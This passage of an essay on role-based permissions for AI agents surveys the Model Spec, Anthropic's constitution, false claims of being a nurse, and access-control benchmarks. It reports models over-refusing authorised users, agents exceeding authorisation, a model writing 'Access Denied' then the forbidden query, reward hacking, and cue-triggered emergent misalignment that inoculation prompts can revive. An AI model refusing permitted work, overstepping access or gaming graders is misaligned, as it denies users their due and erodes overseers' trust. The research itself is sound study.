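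Other courts need not follow Rakoff. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts his decision with another from early 2026, in which a federal court in Michigan considered ChatGPT use by someone conducting a civil case without a lawyer. The two decisions may be partly compatible, since a person without a lawyer has to do the lawyer's work of preparing the case. The Foundation also lists questions Rakoff left open, such as whether a non-public AI tool or a different privacy policy would change the result.

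A more private tool would address only his second reason. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that his reasoning applies to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. It recommends that companies set up legal chatbots as agents of their lawyers and have the lawyers oversee them. Confidentiality can also matter apart from privilege. Smith (2026), in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools*, describes an order that banned putting any material the parties had to disclose to each other into AI tools that might expose it permanently.

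### Whose instructions count

Whatever role an agent has, it needs rules about the roles of the people it deals with. OpenAI's rules are a "chain of command". The October 2025 version of the Spec gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

1. **Root:** rules in the Spec itself that nobody can override.
2. **System:** rules from OpenAI that can vary with the product or with facts about the user, such as age.
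3. **Developer:** instructions from a customer who builds a product on the model.
4. **User:** instructions from the person using the product.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that the context alone can displace.

An instruction from a higher level of authority overrides one from a lower level, and at the same level a later instruction replaces an earlier one. Web pages, quoted documents and the output of other programs have no authority unless an instruction with authority gives them some. This ranking of instructions is much like the priority relation in defeasible logic, with rules ranked first by who issued them and then by date.

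Developer and user are roles in the usual sense, because different people can hold them and one person can hold both. The software labels each message with its sender's role, so a user does not become a developer by claiming to be one. If a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives hints but no solutions, a pupil who asks for the full solution should get a hint. But a developer cannot permit everything. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a library assistant that it may print any book in full. The assistant should refuse a user who asks for one, because the rule on respecting creators' rights ranks above the developer's instruction.

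The 2025 version also has rules on scope. Before a long task, the model and the user should agree on what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. For a business trip to London, the model might propose a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. The model may not exceed the agreed scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest, and any agent it passes work to must keep to the same scope.

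The model also may not appoint itself to enforce the law or morality. OpenAI may report serious threats to the police after a human review, so the company's staff have a permission that its model lacks. Similarly, Thorburn's Minutemen failed because enforcing the border was someone else's role.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant professional norms. A model used on a hospital ward could therefore have to follow some of a nurse's norms without being a nurse.

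Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. Two of the changes he describes matter for permissions. A model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act, and it should not treat its prediction of what a user would decide as the user's actual decision. Thorburn made a similar argument to the second point about officers who would have got a warrant but never asked for one.

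Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (who build products on Claude) and users. These roles depend on a person's position in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt is acting as an operator. Claude should treat an operator rather like a fairly trusted employer, and follow an odd instruction if a legitimate business might plausibly have a reason for it. An operator can restrict or extend what users may ask for, but cannot give them more latitude than operators have, a limit that any delegated permission needs.

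Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October changes, if anything, widened the gap. The two documents are closer on roles, because both rank the company, the business and the user in the same order. The constitution's ranking is looser, since users keep some protections whatever the business wants. Claude should, for example, point a user to emergency help if a life is at risk, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

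OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence alone cannot settle disputed questions of value, and that people can debate a boundary only if it is written down. This is a good argument for fixing in advance who outranks whom, because businesses and users need to know that before they rely on a model. It is less persuasive about whether a particular request fits a particular role, since no list of rules could cover every case. Writing rules down also does not guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI measured overall compliance with the Spec at 87% for its GPT-5.4 Thinking model, up from 72% for the older GPT-4o, although much of the Spec does not concern roles.

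### Limits that no role lifts

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid some kinds of help no matter who asks. OpenAI's red lines, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in 2026, include mass surveillance, child abuse and helping to create biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's constitution has a similar short list of "hard constraints", which no operator or user can override.

The law seldom sets limits that apply regardless of role. A government scientist may lawfully handle a pathogen that anyone else would go to prison for handling. But a model usually cannot check that it is talking to such a scientist, and a mistake could kill many people, so a fixed limit seems right even though it will sometimes block legitimate requests.

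Limits of this kind are also easy to keep consistent. OpenAI says that its root rules are mostly prohibitions and that the model should do nothing if two of them conflict. That avoids the contradiction von Wright found in forbidding both an act and its omission. Doing nothing would not work for every human role, because some roles carry a duty to act, like the therapist's in *Tarasoff*.

### "I am a nurse"

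Neither company's ranking has a level for nurses. If someone using a general-purpose chatbot types "I am a nurse" and asks at what dose a common drug becomes lethal, the message has a user's authority whether or not the claim is true. The claim can still be evidence about who is asking and why, but only weak evidence, because anyone can type it.

How much a person's claim to be a nurse matters depends on what they ask for. It hardly matters if they ask for the normal dose of a painkiller, since that is printed on the packet. If they ask for a named patient's test results, even a true claim is not enough, because the rules require them to be involved in that patient's care. The claim matters mainly for requests between these two, where nurses need the answer but some other people might use it to hurt themselves or someone else.

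Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to answer questions about medication doses more freely when it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pretend to be one. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same setting and choose the best response across all of them. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the model assumes good intentions unless it has evidence against them. OpenAI acknowledges that a model has little information beyond the conversation and rarely has a full picture of the user's situation.

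A claim to hold a role becomes weaker evidence once people learn that it gets them an answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask a question that an AI agent should answer only for nurses, and 200 of them are nurses. If all the nurses mention their job and 40 of the others falsely claim it, 200 of the 240 claims are true, or 83%. If word then spreads that the claim works and 400 of the others make it, only 200 of 600 claims are true, or 33%, even though the nurses behave as before.

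An operator can provide better evidence. If a hospital states in its system prompt that every user has logged in as ward staff, the model has the hospital's statement as well as the user's, and the hospital has taken on some responsibility for being right. Similarly, in agency law, apparent authority can arise from the principal's conduct but not from a stranger's own claim.

A model can check a claim less carefully when believing it would only make the model more cautious. If an adult says she is thirteen and the model believes her, it will be too careful with her for one conversation. Under the constitution, Claude should therefore examine requests to unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

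All of this assumes that a model can keep track of who said what. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that language models infer who is speaking from how text sounds more than from its label.

### Checking the role beforehand

A company can check who someone is before the conversation starts instead of relying on the model's judgment. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

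With this arrangement, a security company does not have to persuade the model of anything in the conversation. Anthropic's staff can look at documents, ask questions and take their time, none of which a model can easily do during a chat. The approval is also a decision by someone with authority over access to the model, so it works more like a warrant than a claim to be a police officer.

However, Anthropic's approval to use Mythos meets only part of what a role-dependent permission requires. A security company that wants to break into a client's network still needs the client's consent, which Anthropic cannot give, just as Coalfire needed consent from whoever controlled the courthouse. An approved organisation also has to make sure that only the right employees use the model, and only for the right work.

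The restriction mainly harms people who have a good reason to use the model but no approval. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need to find its security flaws as urgently as a bank does, but has no organisation to apply through. A small clinic may lack the staff to complete an application, and a student learning to defend networks has no track record to show. They get refusals where an approved competitor would get help from the same underlying model. The restriction could therefore leave some defenders worse equipped than criminals who obtain a less restricted model elsewhere.

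This problem is more serious in some fields than in others. Verification makes good sense for detailed help with dangerous pathogens, because few people need it, most of them work for institutions that a company can identify, and a single mistake could be catastrophic. Refusing everyone who lacks approval does more harm in computer security, where far more people need help, many of them work alone, and the same knowledge is useful for both attack and defence.

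A company could reduce the harm by verifying individuals too, for example through a professional register. A nurse's registration number would help only if the company also checked that it belonged to the person typing it, which means collecting identity documents from people who may not want to hand them over. The company could also grant narrower permissions. The software maintainer could prove that he controls his own project, which is much easier than proving that he is trustworthy in general, and get help finding flaws in that project alone.

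## How well models follow an explicit role policy

A company that has checked who its users are can give a model a written policy for each role. A hospital's policy might let doctors read test results but let billing clerks see only addresses and insurers. Several research groups have tested whether models then answer users who have permission and refuse those who don't.

Most such policies use role-based access control. An administrator assigns permissions to roles and roles to users, so when a clerk moves from billing to admissions, the administrator changes the clerk's role instead of dozens of individual permissions. Roles can also inherit permissions, so a billing manager might have every permission a billing clerk has, plus permission to issue refunds. OpenAI lets companies on its developer platform create their own roles and limit each one to a single project.

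A role alone often doesn't determine which records someone may see. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) therefore proposes two checks for agents in businesses, one on the tool and one on the objects it returns. A store manager may use the ticket search tool, but it returns only tickets from the manager's own store. A hospital needs the second check too, because a treating doctor has that role only for particular patients.

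### Access sets

Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, give a formal version for language models. Let S(r) be the set of requests that belong to role r itself, and let r′ ≤ r mean that r′ is either r or a role whose permissions r inherits. The access set of r is then:

A(r) = the union of S(r′) for every r′ ≤ r

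The model should answer a request from someone in role r if the request is in A(r), and refuse it otherwise. If S(clerk) contains only "look up an insurer" and S(manager) contains only "issue a refund", then A(manager) contains both requests and A(clerk) contains only the first.

Almheiri and colleagues apply this to companies where a boss may see whatever a subordinate may see. That rule would be wrong for a hospital, where the chief executive outranks every doctor but should not read patients' records. The formula still works if r′ ≤ r represents inherited permissions rather than seniority, but then someone has to decide what each role inherits.

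To test whether models can follow a role policy, researchers invented two companies with 20 roles each and fine-tuned small models on examples of answered and refused requests. The models had to learn the policy from these examples because the prompt gave the user's role but not its permissions. One version of Llama 3.1 8B rejected 99.8% of requests from roles that did not exist in the company, but only 74.8% of requests from real roles that lacked permission. The second figure matters more in practice, because a hospital employee who asks for information out of curiosity has a real role there.

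### Database questions with a policy attached

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, put the policy itself in the prompt. They started from Spider and BIRD, two collections of questions about databases. Each question comes with a correct query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. Their extended versions, Spider-ACL and BIRD-ACL, cover 153 and 80 databases, with about 19,600 and 35,800 queries. Every database has four roles:

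- Role 1 can read everything.
- Role 2 can read only some of the tables.
- Role 3 can read every table, but only some of the columns.
- Role 4 can read a few tables that contain nothing sensitive.

A program works out the correct response to each request. The model should write the query if the role can see every table and column the question needs, and refuse otherwise. For example, it should refuse to look up a student's email for someone who can read the student table but not the email column. The marking is therefore exact, but the roles are artificial because the researchers chose the visible tables and columns at random.

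They compared three designs:

1. **One step.** The model sees the question, the database's structure, the user and the policy, and writes either a query or a refusal.
2. **Generator and verifier.** One model writes a query without seeing the policy. A second model checks the query against the policy and either passes it or refuses.
3. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers train a model on permitted questions paired with queries and forbidden questions paired with refusals.

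A model can go wrong by answering a forbidden request (a false permit) or by refusing a permitted one (an over-refusal). Suppose it gets 100 requests, of which the policy forbids 50. It refuses 60 of them, 45 rightly and 15 wrongly. Its refusal precision is the share of its refusals that were right, 45/60 = 0.75. Its refusal recall is the share of forbidden requests that it refused, 45/50 = 0.90. F1 combines the two:

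F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

The 15 over-refusals lowered precision, and the 5 false permits lowered recall. F1 counts both mistakes equally, which a hospital might not want. It also overrates very cautious models. A model that refused all 100 requests would be useless, but it would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

### What the verifier added

Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's F1 on BIRD was 0.701 in one step and 0.852 with a verifier, with gains in both precision and recall. The other three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, also improved on both collections. Mistral had the largest gain on BIRD, from 0.552 to 0.816.

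Mistral's gain is little evidence of how well Mistral follows a role policy, though, because GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and made the decision. When Mistral verified its own queries on BIRD, its F1 was only 0.654. Its recall was 0.919 but its precision was 0.508, which suggests it refused almost everything.

In Klisura and colleagues' results, the verifier did not always help, although they conclude that it consistently does. When the prompt contained worked examples, GPT-4o-mini scored higher in one step than with a verifier (0.832 versus 0.775 on Spider, and 0.780 versus 0.720 on BIRD).

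Fine-tuning gave the best result on Spider, where Mistral scored 0.933. But its training data came only from Spider, and it scored 0.663 on BIRD. If about half of the BIRD requests were forbidden, a model that refused every request would score about the same.

Longer policies made every design worse. The short policies for BIRD averaged about 2,700 characters and the long ones about 22,700. With the long policies, GPT-4o-mini's F1 with a verifier fell from 0.904 to 0.690. Klisura and colleagues also report that false permits rose from 5.5% to 33%. This is hard to reconcile with their recall of 0.974 for long policies, which implies that the verifier missed fewer than 3% of forbidden requests. If the recall figure is right, the main problem with long policies was that permitted requests were refused.

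Mistral occasionally wrote "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. Software that simply extracted the query from the answer would have run it.

### Several permissions at once

The database policies are long lists of simple rules, but an employee's permissions may interact. Someone might have permission to share a project's files, but only with certain partners and only from certain countries. OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark, tests such cases by giving a model one, three or five permissions and having it grant full, partial or no access.

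Klisura and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on it and averaged the F1 scores for the three answers. When the model worked in one step, the average was 0.288 with a single permission and 0.195 with five. With three or more permissions, it never correctly gave full access. Adding a second model to check the first one's plan against fixed rules raised the averages to 0.379 and 0.253, which is still poor. Klisura and colleagues note that GPT-4.1, a stronger model, had also struggled with interacting rules.

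Defeasible logic handles this part easily once somebody has written down the rules and their priorities. A language model is better at reading an employee's request and working out which rules it involves, which is the hard part for a program.

### Stating the permission before answering

In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to write out the authorisation decision before anything else. Suppose a user who has permission for chemistry asks a question about biology. The model first writes that the question needs permission for biology, then that the user has permission for chemistry, then that the two do not match. Finally, it writes its reply, which in this case is a refusal.

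They trained Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in this way and tested them on exam questions, questions about documents and phone commands. The models rejected nearly 100% of unauthorised requests, including those from users with a real permission of the wrong kind. Almheiri and colleagues' models had handled such requests poorly.

The effect on accuracy for authorised users varied by task. On the phone commands, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an ordinary fine-tuned model's. On MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects that each needed its own permission, Mistral's accuracy was 57% instead of 67%. One likely reason is that the model has to name the subject exactly, and if it mistakes one subject for another, it refuses a user who has permission.

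The written steps affect the answer. When the researchers inserted a false statement into one of the steps for authorised users' requests, for example that the permissions did not match, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. For security, it would be more important to know whether a false "match" makes the model answer an unauthorised user.

It would also be safer to have the model identify which permission a request needs and leave the last step, checking whether the user has it, to ordinary code. That step only compares two labels, which code does reliably.

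### Newer models

All the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones on a similar task. Its roles are jobs that would make sense for each database, such as sales analyst, so they are more realistic than random selections of columns. A language model proposed the roles, and four people with database expertise reviewed them. The permissions also distinguish reading data from changing it.

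The table gives violations first and over-refusals second, each as a share of all requests. A model commits a violation when it answers a forbidden request or uses forbidden data to answer a permitted one. LiveSQLBench, the third collection, is modeled on the work of large businesses.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0% / 10.4% | 29.7% / 5.1% | 25.4% / 12.2% |
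| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% / 2.1% | 21.2% / 0.9% | 35.3% / 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% / 3.0% | 7.7% / 1.8% | 13.3% / 8.6% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6% / 2.0% | 10.5% / 0.7% | 17.8% / 4.5% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy much better than GPT-4o-mini but still broke it often on the harder databases. Violations also became more common as questions required combining more tables.

Fei and Yang fine-tuned a small model that had refused almost nothing. It then refused 91% of forbidden requests on Spider, but it also wrongly refused permitted requests that made up a fifth of the total. Since only about half of all requests were permitted, the model refused well over a third of the requests it should have answered.

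The other remedy hid from the model every part of the database that the role could not see. With this change, GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. The model seldom leaked the right answer, but instead of refusing, it guessed at hidden columns or used the visible ones to answer a different question. The user would then get a wrong answer with no sign that a permission was missing.

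*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from around the spring of 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models have come out since. The tests are set in an imaginary consulting firm with six staff, where, for example, only the Head of Strategy may use personnel files. The tests come in pairs. In one family of 45 pairs, the two tests differ only in whether the user making the request has permission. The model passes a pair only if it acts for the user with permission and refuses the other, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

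When the prompt left out the user's permissions, the two halves of each pair looked identical, and the models passed 4.9% of these pairs by chance. When the prompt listed the permissions, they passed 51.8%. In a hospital version of the test, they passed 39.3%.

Siu and colleagues also ran two other families of pairs, in which the request comes from a document. Across all three families, with full information, the models refused 86% of unauthorised requests but carried out only 63% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 carried out 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. By contrast, four models, including GPT-5.4, refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but carried out no more than 61% of authorised ones.

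The researchers examined 500 of the failures on authorised requests. In 22% of them, the model refused because the material was sensitive (e.g. "this is HR data"), even though the user was allowed to have it. In another 12%, the model responded that an authorisation was missing, with no basis for this in the prompt. A few failures were partly due to the test's five-turn limit.

The models that refuse because a file contains HR data seem to make the mistake Hohfeld warned about. A file's sensitivity is evidence that the person asking may lack permission, but the list of permissions already specified whether they had it.

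### What a check outside the model can settle

These results strongly support enforcing permissions outside the model. A database that checks the user's role before it runs a query applies the same rule every time, however the request is worded. Siu and colleagues conclude that the checks belong in the software around the model, and Fei and Yang also want databases to keep enforcing permissions.

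But an outside check can only block unauthorised actions. Siu and colleagues calculated that if software stopped every unauthorised action in their tests, the models would still pass only 63% of pairs, because the software cannot carry out a permitted action that the model never attempts. Fei and Yang give the example of a sales analyst who asks which departments sell most per employee. The model writes a query that uses the staff table, which the analyst is not allowed to see, and the database rejects it. No data leaks, but the analyst gets an error message instead of an explanation or a query that would have worked.

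An outside check also needs a rule to apply, and the purpose of a request is hard to put in a table. The doctor from another ward may open a record for a clinical audit but not out of curiosity, even though the role and the record are the same in both cases. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a partial solution. Its software starts with everything a role may do, uses a classifier to narrow this to what the current task needs, and then applies fixed bans on dangerous combinations, such as reading private data and untrusted content while being able to send messages outside the company. Misleading text in the task can fool the classifier, for example if the curious doctor types "clinical audit", and this is part of the reason for the bans.

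An agent can use its permissions for the wrong purpose even when the user is honest. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) points out that role-based systems assume a program will do what the role's designers expected, whereas an agent decides what to do as it works. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that agents exceeded their limits without any attacker, mostly by collecting too much data early in a task. These breaches were usually avoidable, since in 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without one. For example, a role table that gives a hospital's agent access to the whole patient record would not stop it from reading psychiatric notes to book physiotherapy.

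A permission table can let any doctor open any record in an emergency, but the software that applies it cannot check whether there is one. A model might find evidence that there isn't, such as the patient's discharge last week. But models make mistakes reading even explicit lists of permissions, so it would be a mistake to let one decide whether to grant emergency ("break-glass") access. A model could instead help whoever reviews that access afterwards by flagging implausible reasons for it.

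When there is time, an agent can also consult the person it works for. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents that did so exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The agents that asked may have been more careful anyway, so asking may not have caused the whole difference.

Inference is the hardest case for a check outside the model. Fei and Yang describe a user who may see hourly wages and hours worked but not salaries. The user can multiply wages by hours to get salaries, and a database that checks permissions by column would allow it. Similarly, a hospital clerk who books six appointments for a patient at a chemotherapy unit can guess the diagnosis without opening any clinical notes. The hospital cannot hide the appointments, because booking them is the clerk's job. It could tell the model not to answer questions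 about diagnoses from appointment data, but this works only if the model recognises such questions in every form. The clerk can still guess unaided, but an agent could do so for every patient in the hospital within minutes. Software outside the model could prevent that by limiting how many patients' appointments one request can cover.

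## How far a learned permission reaches

A model that learns a permission from examples has to infer who the permission covers. Suppose a hospital has sealed one patient's file, and a learner sees an on-duty ward doctor open it. The permission might cover the 10 doctors on duty on that ward, all 40 doctors in the hospital or all 200 members of staff. All three readings fit the example, and if the learner has no reason to prefer one, each starts with a probability of one third.

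What the example adds depends on how it reached the learner. Suppose someone picked it at random from all the people who have permission. The chance of picking this particular doctor is 1/10 if only the ward doctors have permission, 1/40 if all the hospital's doctors do, and 1/200 if all staff do. Under Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The equal starting probabilities cancel out:

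P(ward doctors only) = (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/40 + 1/200) ≈ 0.77

Each further example multiplies in the same three chances again:

| Examples seen | 10 ward doctors | 40 hospital doctors | 200 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

Psychologists call this the size principle. The examples most strongly support the smallest group that fits them, because they would be unlikely to all come from one ward if the permission were wider.

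Suppose instead that the learner spends the day on the ward and notes whether each doctor there can open the file. Under all three readings, every one of them can, so the probabilities stay at one third whether the learner sees one example or a hundred. Training data are often collected this way. If a hospital tries out an AI agent on one ward and trains the next version on the logs, the logs will show only ward doctors opening files, because nobody else was there.

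A single refusal can rule out readings that a hundred such examples would leave open. If the records office turns away a doctor from another ward because she lacks permission, both wider readings are wrong, since either would have let her in. If it turns away a porter, only the all-staff reading is wrong, and the probability of each of the other two rises to one half.

### How people judge the scope of a rule

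People face the same problem. Nobody gives a child a list of everyone who may not take money from a shop's till, but children still learn that only cashiers may. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain word learning, can help explain how people learn fine moral distinctions.

One such distinction is between causing a bad outcome and merely allowing it. When Nichols and colleagues showed people a single violation of an unfamiliar rule, in which someone caused the outcome on purpose, people inferred that the rule banned only causing it. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that one example can be enough because most of the rules people have already learned are about what people do, not what they let happen, and they expect a new rule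 to be similar.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether the size principle applies to judgments about whom a rule covers. They told 480 adults about an island where two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, lived together. About a third of each group wore ribbons. The participants learned from a video that four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were each breaking a rule. They then judged whether ribbon-wearers in the other group were breaking it too.

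When the four examples came from a group that made up 20% of the island, people extended the rule to the other group 28% of the time. This rose to 39% when the group was half the island and 48% when it was 80%. The size principle predicts an increase, since drawing four examples in a row from a small group is a greater coincidence. But a learner who gave both readings equal starting probabilities would have extended the rule much less often, about 0.1%, 6% and 29% of the time. Children aged five and six applied the rule widely whatever the size of the group.

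Partington and colleagues conclude that people may lean towards rules that cover everyone, but a fixed lean can't be the whole explanation. Matching the answers for the smallest group would require starting odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of the wide rule, while the largest group would require only about 2 to 1. Another possible explanation is that many participants did not treat the four ribbon-wearers as a random draw. Whoever made the video might have had many reasons for showing only Glerks, in which case the examples would be weak evidence about Hibbles.

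This experiment was also about a prohibition, and reading a prohibition too widely is fairly safe. Someone who does so with a ban on ribbons leaves off a ribbon for no reason, but reading the hospital's permission too widely may open the sealed file to 190 people who should not see it.

### Too wide, too narrow or tied to the wrong cue

A model that learns "hospital doctors" when the hospital meant only the ward doctors has too wide a permission and will wrongly let in 30 people. The opposite mistake, learning "ward doctors" when the hospital meant all its doctors, makes the permission too narrow, and the model will turn away 30 people who should get in. More varied examples would help with both.

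A permission can also depend on the wrong cue, as when a model gives medical test results to anyone who writes in clinical shorthand. More examples in which all the doctors use shorthand and nobody else does will not help, and the model will pass every test that follows the same pattern. It will then answer a stranger who has picked up the shorthand (a false permit) and refuse a treating doctor who writes plainly (an over-refusal).

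The same mistakes can concern acts, times and purposes as well as people. A doctor's permission to open the file does not include permission to alter it, so a model that learns "ward doctors may do what they like with this file" has learned too broad a range of permitted acts. Most of the evidence from training language models concerns mistakes about acts and cues.

### The same code, with and without a request

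In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not warn of them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misaligned, meaning harmful or deceptive, in many other situations.

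Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what to avoid. These models did not seem to become misaligned. The researchers reasoned that a well-meaning assistant might write flawed code for a teacher, so the examples are not evidence of malice.

Suppose 1% of programmers are malicious, and that half of the malicious ones would put a security flaw in a given program, while only 1% of the others would do so by mistake. A flaw nobody asked for then raises the probability that its author is malicious from 1% to about 34%. If a teacher asked for the flaw, any programmer would have supplied it, so the probability stays at 1%. Similarly, a new nurse who sees a doctor reading a stranger's file may think the doctor is nosy, until the nurse learns that the doctor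 is treating that patient.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the teaching data again and asked them eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. But when the researchers surrounded each question with text about preparing materials for a class, an average of 7.1% of its answers were misaligned across seven training runs. One answer to a question about gender roles was that women belong in the kitchen. Versions of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers, with or without the class text.

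The added text contained no request for anything bad, and even included a statement that the answer would have no deliberate errors. The requests in training had permitted one kind of act, writing flawed code for someone who wanted it. GPT-4.1 seems to have learned something closer to "behave badly when the prompt is about teaching". This rule is too broad, because it covers far more than code, and it depends on the wrong cue, a mention of a class rather than a request for flaws.

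GPT-4o hardly did this, with a rate of 0.3% for the text about a class and 0.4% for a template that resembled code. The experiment does not explain why the two models differ, so we cannot assume that every model trained on permitted bad behaviour has this problem.

### Why a stated permission limits what a model learns

If a teacher's request can keep a model from becoming misaligned, developers can add such requests on purpose. In October 2025, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues proposed this method, called "inoculation prompting", in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. When training data contain unwanted behaviour, the developer adds an instruction that asks for or allows it, then removes the instruction after training.

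Tan and colleagues' simplest demonstration used maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on them learns both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and then removed it for testing, GPT-4.1 answered in English but still often used capitals.

Wichers and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that cheated by working only for the one test the model could see. They added an instruction to write code that would pass this test and fail on other inputs. The model later cheated less, and solved more problems properly, than one trained without the instruction. The method also reduced toxic replies, agreement with users' wrong answers to maths problems, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

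Asking for a behavior in the training prompt can keep a model from learning it as a general habit, because training changes a model more when an example is more surprising. The surprise of an answer with probability p is −log₂ p bits. If a model would answer in Spanish once in 1,000 times, a Spanish answer carries about 10 bits of surprise. If the prompt tells it to speak Spanish and it would then do so nine times in ten, the same answer carries about 0.15 bits, so training on it barely changes the model's general habits.

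Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a more formal account for training that rewards preferred answers. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and let π* be the same for the ideally trained model. Let cᵢ(x, y) measure how strongly the answer shows property i, such as politeness or being in Spanish. Then, if the rewarded properties are independent of each other:

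log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

Here β controls how closely training keeps the model to its original behaviour, and K depends only on the prompt. If an added instruction already makes Spanish answers more likely by as much as the reward would, the first term includes that preference and training adds nothing. The preference then disappears when the developer removes the instruction. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" a property, since a temporary context can account for it. They tested the idea by planting traits such as overconfidence in 5% of a model's training data, and inoculation substantially reduced how often the trained model showed them.

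The meaning of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues found that describing the assistant as malicious, or as prone to subtle coding errors, prevented most of the misalignment from insecure code, but a very similar prompt that did not mention errors failed. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions usually worked better during training if they brought out the bad behaviour more strongly beforehand. Small changes in wording can also spoil the effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

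The most important test so far was in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards success. Models trained this way can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task, which is called reward hacking, and can become broadly misaligned as a result. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that inoculation prompting reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90%. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

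Attempts to replicate the result outside Anthropic have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose faulty tests it could pass only by cheating. Some prompts stated that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Models trained with such a prompt learned to cheat but were otherwise about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

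### How the behaviour comes back

Conditional misalignment is bad behaviour that ordinary tests miss and that appears when a prompt resembles the training context. It can arise without any stated permission. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead.

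Inoculation prompts can become cues of the same kind. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting model gave few misaligned answers without a system prompt, but many more with the system prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already found that "You write secure code" could bring back the bad behaviour.

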